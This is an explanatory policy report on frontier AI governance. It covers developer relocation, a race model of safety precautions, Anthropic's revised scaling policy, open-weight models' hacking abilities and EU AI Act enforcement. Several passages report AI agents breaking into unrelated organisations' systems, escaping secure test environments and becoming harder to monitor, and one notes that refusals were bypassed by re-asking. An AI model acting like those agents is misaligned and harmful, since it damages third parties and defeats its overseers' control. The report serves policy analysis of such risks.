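The Recursive, a publication about European start-ups, reports that the United States controls roughly three-quarters of the world's frontier AI computing power, but it gives no source for the figure. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, put Europe's share of global AI infrastructure at under 5% in a research note that DW reported. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but both suggest that no European country could soon host a frontier developer's work.

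A developer that moved to Berlin might still rent data-centre capacity from the same American companies as before, because American firms supply about 70% of Europe's cloud market.

Capital is almost as concentrated. American start-ups raised roughly $340 billion of venture capital in 2025, about six times as much as European ones. Private investment in AI is nearly ten times as large in the United States as in the EU.

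A company that has already raised its money depends less on local investors. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. But it had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, six times its cash. To pay for that, it will need customers, lenders and shareholders for years, and an American asset freeze could cut it off from most of them.

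These contracts also tie the company more closely to the United States. Besides the Nscale deal, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres by June, according to London Mercury's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. A developer can move its legal seat in a few months, but it cannot move a campus in West Virginia.

### European offers to Anthropic

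Anthropic's disputes with the US government prompted several countries to try to attract the company. In March 2026 Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, proposed that Germany and the European Commission offer it a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich. European pension funds and other European investors would put money into the company, and governments would promise to work with it.

Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, told DW's *AI* (2026) that this was a "very, very nice idea" but unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors included Amazon and Google, and it relied on American cloud computing and capital markets, so a move might endanger its contracts and funding. Abbou thought a joint laboratory in Europe was more practical. Mieves himself thought success was unlikely and said he wanted to make Europeans think bigger.

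Austria went further in June, while the export controls were in force. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He promised legal certainty, market access and capital, but did not explain how any of it would work, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he could have meant anything from a subsidiary to a shareholding.

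A subsidiary would not have kept Fable 5 running in Vienna. The order barred foreign nationals wherever they were, so the subsidiary's Austrian staff would have lost access too. Pröll's plan could have secured the supply only if the EU had held a copy of the weights outside American control, and Washington could have forbidden the export of that copy.

Britain's approach was more modest. Officials at the science department drew up proposals for a bigger London office and a dual listing, in which Anthropic would sell its shares in both London and New York. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that Downing Street supported the work and that officials planned to present the proposals when Dario Amodei visited in late May. The company already had around 200 employees in Britain, according to AI News. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that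 a person familiar with the discussions considered the dual listing aspirational and unlikely.

The more modest offer suited what developers were already doing. By June, Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding in London and taking a record amount of office space (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). In October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a memorandum with the government there on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Anthropic remained under American jurisdiction after these moves.

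A new office brings researchers whom the local safety body's testers can meet and perhaps hire, and local law can apply to the work done there. But the company can keep its weights in San Francisco and decide there who sees them.

### Manus and China

The clearest case of an AI company leaving its home country is the start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that can, for example, research a market or build a website. Chinese founders started the company in China. In 2025 it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and cut most of its remaining Chinese workforce. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

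China's Commerce Ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In March the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

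Manus had therefore relocated successfully by most ordinary measures, but its home government still claimed a veto over its sale. China let the company move to Singapore and intervened only when an American rival bought it. This fits Woodruff's view that governments care most about who ends up controlling the technology. It also suggests that a company cannot be sure it is free of its home government's control just because it was allowed to leave.

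The Manus case is weaker evidence about what would happen to OpenAI or Anthropic. Manus was much easier to move because it relied mainly on models that other companies had built, so it had no frontier weights to smuggle out and no giant data centres to abandon. China can also stop people from travelling with far less interference from courts than an American president would face. A US administration that wanted to stop a company's founders from leaving would have to charge them with a crime or find some other ground that a judge would accept.

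### Google DeepMind's two governments

The question of leaving home is hard to apply to Google DeepMind because its laboratory and its owner are in different countries. It was founded in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Britain is its home country because its headquarters are there, but its American parent controls its budget and decides when to release its models.

Parliament can therefore regulate Google DeepMind's research in London, and the US Commerce Department could restrict a model developed in the United States or with controlled American technology. If the department sent Google a letter about a Gemini model on the same terms as its letter about Fable 5, every researcher in London who was not a US citizen or permanent resident would lose access to the model, even if they had helped to build it.

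DeepMind could not choose on its own to leave either government's jurisdiction. Its founders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its main AI research team in California, which tied the London researchers more closely to the rest of the company.

Google, on the other hand, could reduce its dependence on London without a formal relocation. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, British ministers can block or undo takeovers in sensitive industries, including AI, but the Act came too late for Google's purchase of DeepMind. It would also do little to stop Google from gradually shifting work to California, for example by hiring its next thousand researchers there, because ministers would have no takeover to block.

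## How competition weakens testing even when no firm moves

A developer that doesn't relocate and gives testers access can still leave them too little time because a rival is about to launch. Competition can also make the developer reluctant to act on their findings, since customers who don't want to wait may go to a less careful company. Researchers often model this pressure as a race, and the best-known model is simple enough to work through by hand.

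### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

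Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.0, its rival has 0.8, and both know this. The rival can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. At enmity 1 it gains nothing from the leader's success, so it will undercut the leader whenever it can. If the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with 0.39. The leader would then have to lower its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2. The rival would then need a safety level below zero to win, so the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

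Armstrong and colleagues show that when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The rival could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.2, but it would do equally well by letting the leader win, because it values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, and half of 0.4 is 0.2.

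Their model has no legal minimum for safety, but one is easy to add. The table compares a minimum of 0.5 for the leader alone with the same minimum for both developers.

| Rule | Winner | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Leader | 80% | 60% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader alone | Rival | About 70% | About 70% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both | Leader | About 30% | About 30% |

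If the safety minimum applies only to the leader, the leader's score cannot exceed 0.5, so the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.3. If it applies to both firms, the rival's score cannot exceed 0.3. The leader can then raise its own safety to about 0.7 without losing, and it does so even though the law requires less.

A minimum safety level that applies only to the leader has no effect if it is no higher than the level the leader would have chosen anyway. If it is higher, the rival can gain by undercutting the leader to win the race. A mild minimum can be the worst of all. At enmity 1, a minimum of 0.3 would let the rival win with a safety level just under 0.1, raising the chance of disaster from 80% to about 90%.

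In the paper's model, disaster can become more likely when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, it averages 67%, because a leader with a close rival now knows it must cut its precautions. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%.

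This is awkward for government testers because they publish comparisons of how capable different developers' models are. The harm is probably small, because a company can test a rival's released model for itself. A government finding about an unreleased model would give rivals more new information.

### What the result depends on

The model describes a single race with one winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that comes second can still make money. Developers therefore have less reason to take risks on any single launch, and they can see how careful their rivals were last time before deciding what to do next.

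The model also assumes that a disaster harms everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models a race with many rounds, in which careless developers move faster but bear the risk of a setback themselves. A company that faces a lawsuit after its AI agent damages a customer's network is closer to this second case. It has its own reason to test, but less reason to prevent harm to people who will never be able to make it pay compensation.

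*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the risk of a terrible disaster might not make developers slow down. In standard investment theory, waiting becomes more valuable as mistakes become more costly. But if the winner gains a large advantage, the fear of coming second can outweigh the value of waiting. In the paper's model, developers then race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be.

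The model's weakest assumption is perhaps that every bit of safety slows development by the same amount. A test that runs while engineers finish the product may not delay the launch at all, and a repair that takes a day barely delays it. The model applies better to precautions that slow a firm substantially, such as delaying a release for months, than to the quick fixes that government testers have usually obtained.

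### Less time for testing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace.

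It is harder to show that competition has shortened any particular test. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended four days before launch. Competition could explain both, but a company without close rivals would also want to start selling its product. There appears to be no public record of managers shortening a test because of a rival's launch.

Testing can also fall behind when no company cuts it short. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show whether the risk is low or high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A government body that runs a careful uplift study faces the same problem, and may learn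 a great deal about a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised stronger protections as models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

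On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the measures it planned to take whatever its rivals did from more ambitious ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the more ambitious measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic justified the new policy with reasoning much like the race model's. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, Anthropic argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

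There were reasons besides competition. Anthropic said in its announcement that testers often could not tell whether a model had definitely crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking other companies to act. Governments had also become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety. And one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections by itself. RAND, a research organisation, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

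A national testing body might help with the uncertainty about thresholds, because its evidence would come from outside the company and could apply to every developer. It could do much less about the other problems.

The policy's appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
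- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

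None of these commitments requires a delay when Anthropic has one close, careless rival. In the race model, the leader cuts its precautions most in this situation. However, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies already create, the policy requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the risk report.

Critics thought the change did lasting damage. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. That last conclusion goes too far, because the old policy did affect what companies did. Anthropic says it developed better filters against biological and chemical misuse to comply with the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted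 broadly similar policies within months of the first version, so competition can spread good practice as well as weaken it.

But Anthropic rewrote the promise before reaching the capability levels at which keeping it would have been hardest, and had issued three further versions by the end of May 2026. AISI could not have stopped the first rewrite, and a government that relies on company policies instead of legislation must expect such changes.

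The February policy also offered outsiders more information. Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, covering some models that it used only internally. If a report on a highly capable model left out important information, at least one outside reviewer would see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company.

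### Open-weight models and the shrinking gap

Testers and cooperative developers can agree on strong safeguards for a closed model, but those safeguards lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally capable model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

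AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from suitable for technical beginners to suitable for experts with ten years' experience. It also used simulated networks that require a long series of steps. The hacking results in the table are from AISI, and the general ability results are from CAISI.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Comparable closed models | Approximate gap |
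|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | Leading models of 8 months earlier | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

These estimates depend on the test, and AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The estimates do not show whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the gap could widen again.

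An early sign came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July and planned to make open-weight by the end of the month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading American models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks.

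Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before Mythos Preview in April. Within about three months, a model due for open release could sometimes break into a small, weakly defended company on its own, though much less reliably than Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A developer that publishes its model's weights has few ways to provide better protection, even if it wants to. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor users, block requests and ban people. When the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without those controls, and further training can often remove the model's refusals.

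Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a closed model's filter keeps refusing a security engineer's legitimate requests, the engineer can switch to an open model that costs less and rarely refuses. This gives closed developers a commercial reason to keep their safeguards light. How often engineers switch is unclear, but the pressure will probably grow as the capability gap shrinks.

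Safeguards on closed models still give defenders time. If AISI helps a developer block a dangerous use, attackers may have to wait four to seven months for an open model that can do the same thing. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, but if they don't, the safeguard will mostly have postponed the harm.

### Whether safety rules would hand the lead to China

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that safety rules would slow American and British developers but not Chinese ones, so the lead would pass to companies that took less care. This matches the race model in which a minimum safety standard applies only to the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes this reasoning, presents it as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

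The concern has some basis. A former leader of the State Department's AI diplomacy argued in Just Security in August 2026 that American developers test their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. The former official also accused the international policy community of scrutinising American models while giving Chinese ones "a free pass". Until 2026, AISI's published tests covered only American systems, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone AISI assessment. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat unpublished inside the government.

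That criticism applies more to what AISI published than to what it tested, because AISI had been testing open-weight models internally in 2025. CAISI also published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, that year. NIST reported that the model was worse at hacking and software engineering than American models released before it, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Chinese developers also face compulsory security assessments at home, although these may not cover the dangers AISI looks for.

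Whether a safety rule would make America lose its lead depends mostly on how much delay it causes. CAISI estimated America's general lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight months, or 35 weeks. A two-week test before each release would use up about 6% of that. These delays would not add up if the company kept working on its next model during the test. If development stopped during each test, a company with two major releases a year would lose four weeks a year and take more than eight years to lose the lead, assuming both sides otherwise moved at the same speed. A single six-month pause that applied only to American companies would use up most of the lead.

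The country that built a model also keeps it while public release is delayed, because the developer still has it and, under the American review scheme, the government may too. A delay might even slow foreign rivals that train models on a released model's answers. The argument about China is therefore a weak objection to a short test, but a much stronger one to a long pause by one country.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is not in a country's own interest because it increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect, and makes the other side more likely to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, one country's choice does not affect its rival's. But if China speeds up because America does, America's decision to race partly creates the danger that was supposed to justify it.

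*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each government would have to think a disaster likely enough, and the prize for winning small enough, to prefer stopping. Governments may disagree about both. They would also need to check that others had stopped, which is harder than checking a released model.

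### Developers who ask for rules

In September 2026, several leaders of AI developers asked for tighter rules, which one would not expect if competition always pushed developers towards less safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task (Amodei, 2026). He feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

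Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

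Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. The evaluators would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, which would let them see decisions that AISI's tests rarely cover. Anthropic can take this step alone because evaluators inside the company need not delay its launches much, but it did not promise to slow down alone. The offer also contrasted with its conduct that month, when it released two models without giving them to AISI, although the White House had asked it to withhold new models.

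The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly supported the proposals on the day Amodei published them. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One was President Trump, who rejected the calls for regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

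Developers can also stop work without waiting for their rivals. According to a Fortune headline of 26 September, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. A company may find such a pause easier to justify than a general slowdown because it can resume once it has repaired a specific fault.

Many people suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect their position. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. A costly testing regime could have that effect, because OpenAI can spread the expense over far more customers than a start-up can.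 An agreed slowdown would also let today's leaders save money without losing ground to each other.

Self-interest does not make the proposals wrong, though. In the worked example at enmity 1, a common minimum of 0.5 gives the leader a selfish reason to ask for it, because it raises the leader's chance of success from 20% to about 70%, but it also cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to about 30%. Lawmakers could accept the common minimum and still reject features that mainly keep newcomers out. Anthropic's policy suggests that governments should spare smaller developers unnecessary costs, and a rule that covered only the most capable models would avoid much of that burden.

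### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions worth less.

The subscribers' lawsuit relies mainly on the public exchange of 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed Amodei's proposals. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that coordination began earlier. That statement seems weak evidence of a secret deal, because its signatories publicly asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing down.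 Endorsing an essay is also not the same as agreeing on how much to slow down and when. But the lawsuit could affect the companies even if it fails, because their lawyers may advise them to avoid even useful conversations about safety while it continues.

The companies' leaders disagreed about how much the law restricted coordination. Amodei thought some forms of it would need government support and suggested "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin the work.

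The subscribers complain that the companies took a "shortcut" and tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. A law that required every developer to allow the same test for the same length of time would avoid much of their objection, because each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

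## Which legal powers work wherever a developer is based

A law that requires the same test of every developer has to cover foreign companies, but most governments have no authority over a head office in San Francisco or Hangzhou. They can still decide who may sell to their own citizens, and market-access rules use that power. The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious such rule for frontier models, and the EU began enforcing its provisions on those models only in August 2026.

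### How the AI Act reaches a foreign developer

The EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many kinds of task.

All providers of these models must keep certain technical records, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

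A developer must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before its release, whereas AISI depends on the developer to mention it.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, but mainly to postpone its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments also extended the AI Office's supervision to some products that developers build on their own models.

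### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | The Office can demand the records a developer must keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance | The developer writes the answers |
| Evaluate a model | The Office or independent experts can test the model | The Office needs specific grounds |
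| Require changes | The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody can recall downloaded weights |
| Fine | The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings |

The power to evaluate comes closest to what AISI lacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also tell the developer not to log what the testers do. AISI had to negotiate for that protection in 2023, and it dropped its request for weights.

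But the Act does not provide for a routine test before every release. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. An independent panel of 60 experts can prompt such an investigation by sending the Office an alert. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence that the developer broke the rules and that serious harm is possible.

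A developer that refuses these requests for information can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would be about $2 billion, but the actual maximum would be lower because the Act uses the previous year's turnover.

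The Office has fewer staff than its powers might suggest. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has the staff but no legal power to obtain a model. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with developers in the previous 12 months. That could make it harder to appoint the most experienced evaluators, since many of them have worked for the companies they would be testing.

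### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Office did not send requests to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

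Public pressure on the Commission grew after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems that summer. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall a model in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents.

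In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This gives the Commission a small but real advantage over AISI. A company that volunteers information decides when it has said enough, but the Commission could disagree and ask again under threat of a fine.

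The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings against both companies to open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

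By then there was no public sign that the Commission had used its power to evaluate a model, ordered a recall or fined a developer under these rules. Foreign companies answered its letters in the first four months, but it is not yet clear whether the Commission can make one of them change a model.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how a developer can meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

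| Developer | Position on the list published in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | Signed the whole Code |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |
| Meta | Refused to sign |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers | Absent |

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still under the AI Office's authority, and the Commission can still demand its records and fine it. AISI's arrangements are voluntary, so Meta can decline to work with AISI without facing any further action.

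The Code makes the Act easier to follow, but much of the evidence still comes from developers. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used.

### Models that a developer uses but does not sell

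A rule that applies to sales is weak if the most dangerous model is not for sale. The annotated text in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also exempts a developer's own models when it uses them for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product it sells and do not affect people's rights.

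The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may test this limit, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission can reasonably argue that EU law applies to a model that a company is testing and plans to sell, since the duty to notify begins during development. The argument is much weaker for a model that a company keeps permanently for its own engineers, and the company could use such a model for months without any clear duty under EU law. If an agent escaped, it could harm European organisations even though no European could buy the model.

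Lawmakers could narrow this gap without claiming authority over a laboratory in California. As a condition of selling a model in Europe, they could require a company to disclose whether it uses a more capable one internally, including abroad, and what tests that model has passed. This would not cover a developer that sold nothing in Europe, but few frontier developers could afford to stay out of such a large market.

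### Whether European rules spread abroad

A sales rule protects people outside the territory only if the company also changes what it does elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the Brussels effect and identified five conditions for it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted her conditions to AI while the EU AI Act was still a proposal. They write that a company must decide whether to stay in the EU market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or make a separate version for the EU.

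| Bradford's condition | Frontier AI in 2026 | Favours a worldwide effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A large market | About 450 million people, whom a few multinational developers supply | Yes |
| Capacity to make and enforce rules | Strong powers, but few staff working on AI safety | Partly |
| Strict rules | Wider in scope than any American state law | Yes |
| A target that cannot easily move | Customers stay in Europe, but a company can withhold a product from them | Partly |
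| A product that is costly to divide | True of training and security, but not of filters or launch dates | Depends on the duty |

The fourth condition is about relocation. Bradford observed that rules on consumer markets are harder to escape than rules on capital, because a company can move its money but not its European consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung broaden the condition to ask how much demand and supply would shrink if a rule made products more expensive or worse. A developer would have more reason to stay if customers valued its model enough to accept a slower or more cautious version.

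The fifth condition probably matters most for safety testing. Suppose EU law required a filter that would cost a developer $80 million a year in lost customers outside Europe, and that running a second version without the filter would cost $150 million. The developer would save money by using the filter everywhere. Suppose instead that the law required a 60-day wait before each of two releases a year, and that each new model earned $8 million a day outside Europe. Waiting everywhere would cost the developer $960 million a year. Launching elsewhere first would cost almost nothing extra, and Europeans would get each model two months later.

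The AI Act is therefore more likely to spread better safeguards than to spread slower releases. Some of its duties are hard to confine to Europe. A developer that protects a model's weights from theft protects them for everyone, and an evaluation of a model's ability to help build weapons gives the same result everywhere. But a developer can easily apply a filter only to users in certain countries.

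Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect from the rules on high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed. They were less sure about the large models on which other products are built, but thought these might change worldwide if complying meant altering them fundamentally.

European rules can also spread when other legislatures copy them. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this unlikely at the US federal level but plausible in some states, especially California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that American state laws and the EU's Code now share four basic requirements. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them.

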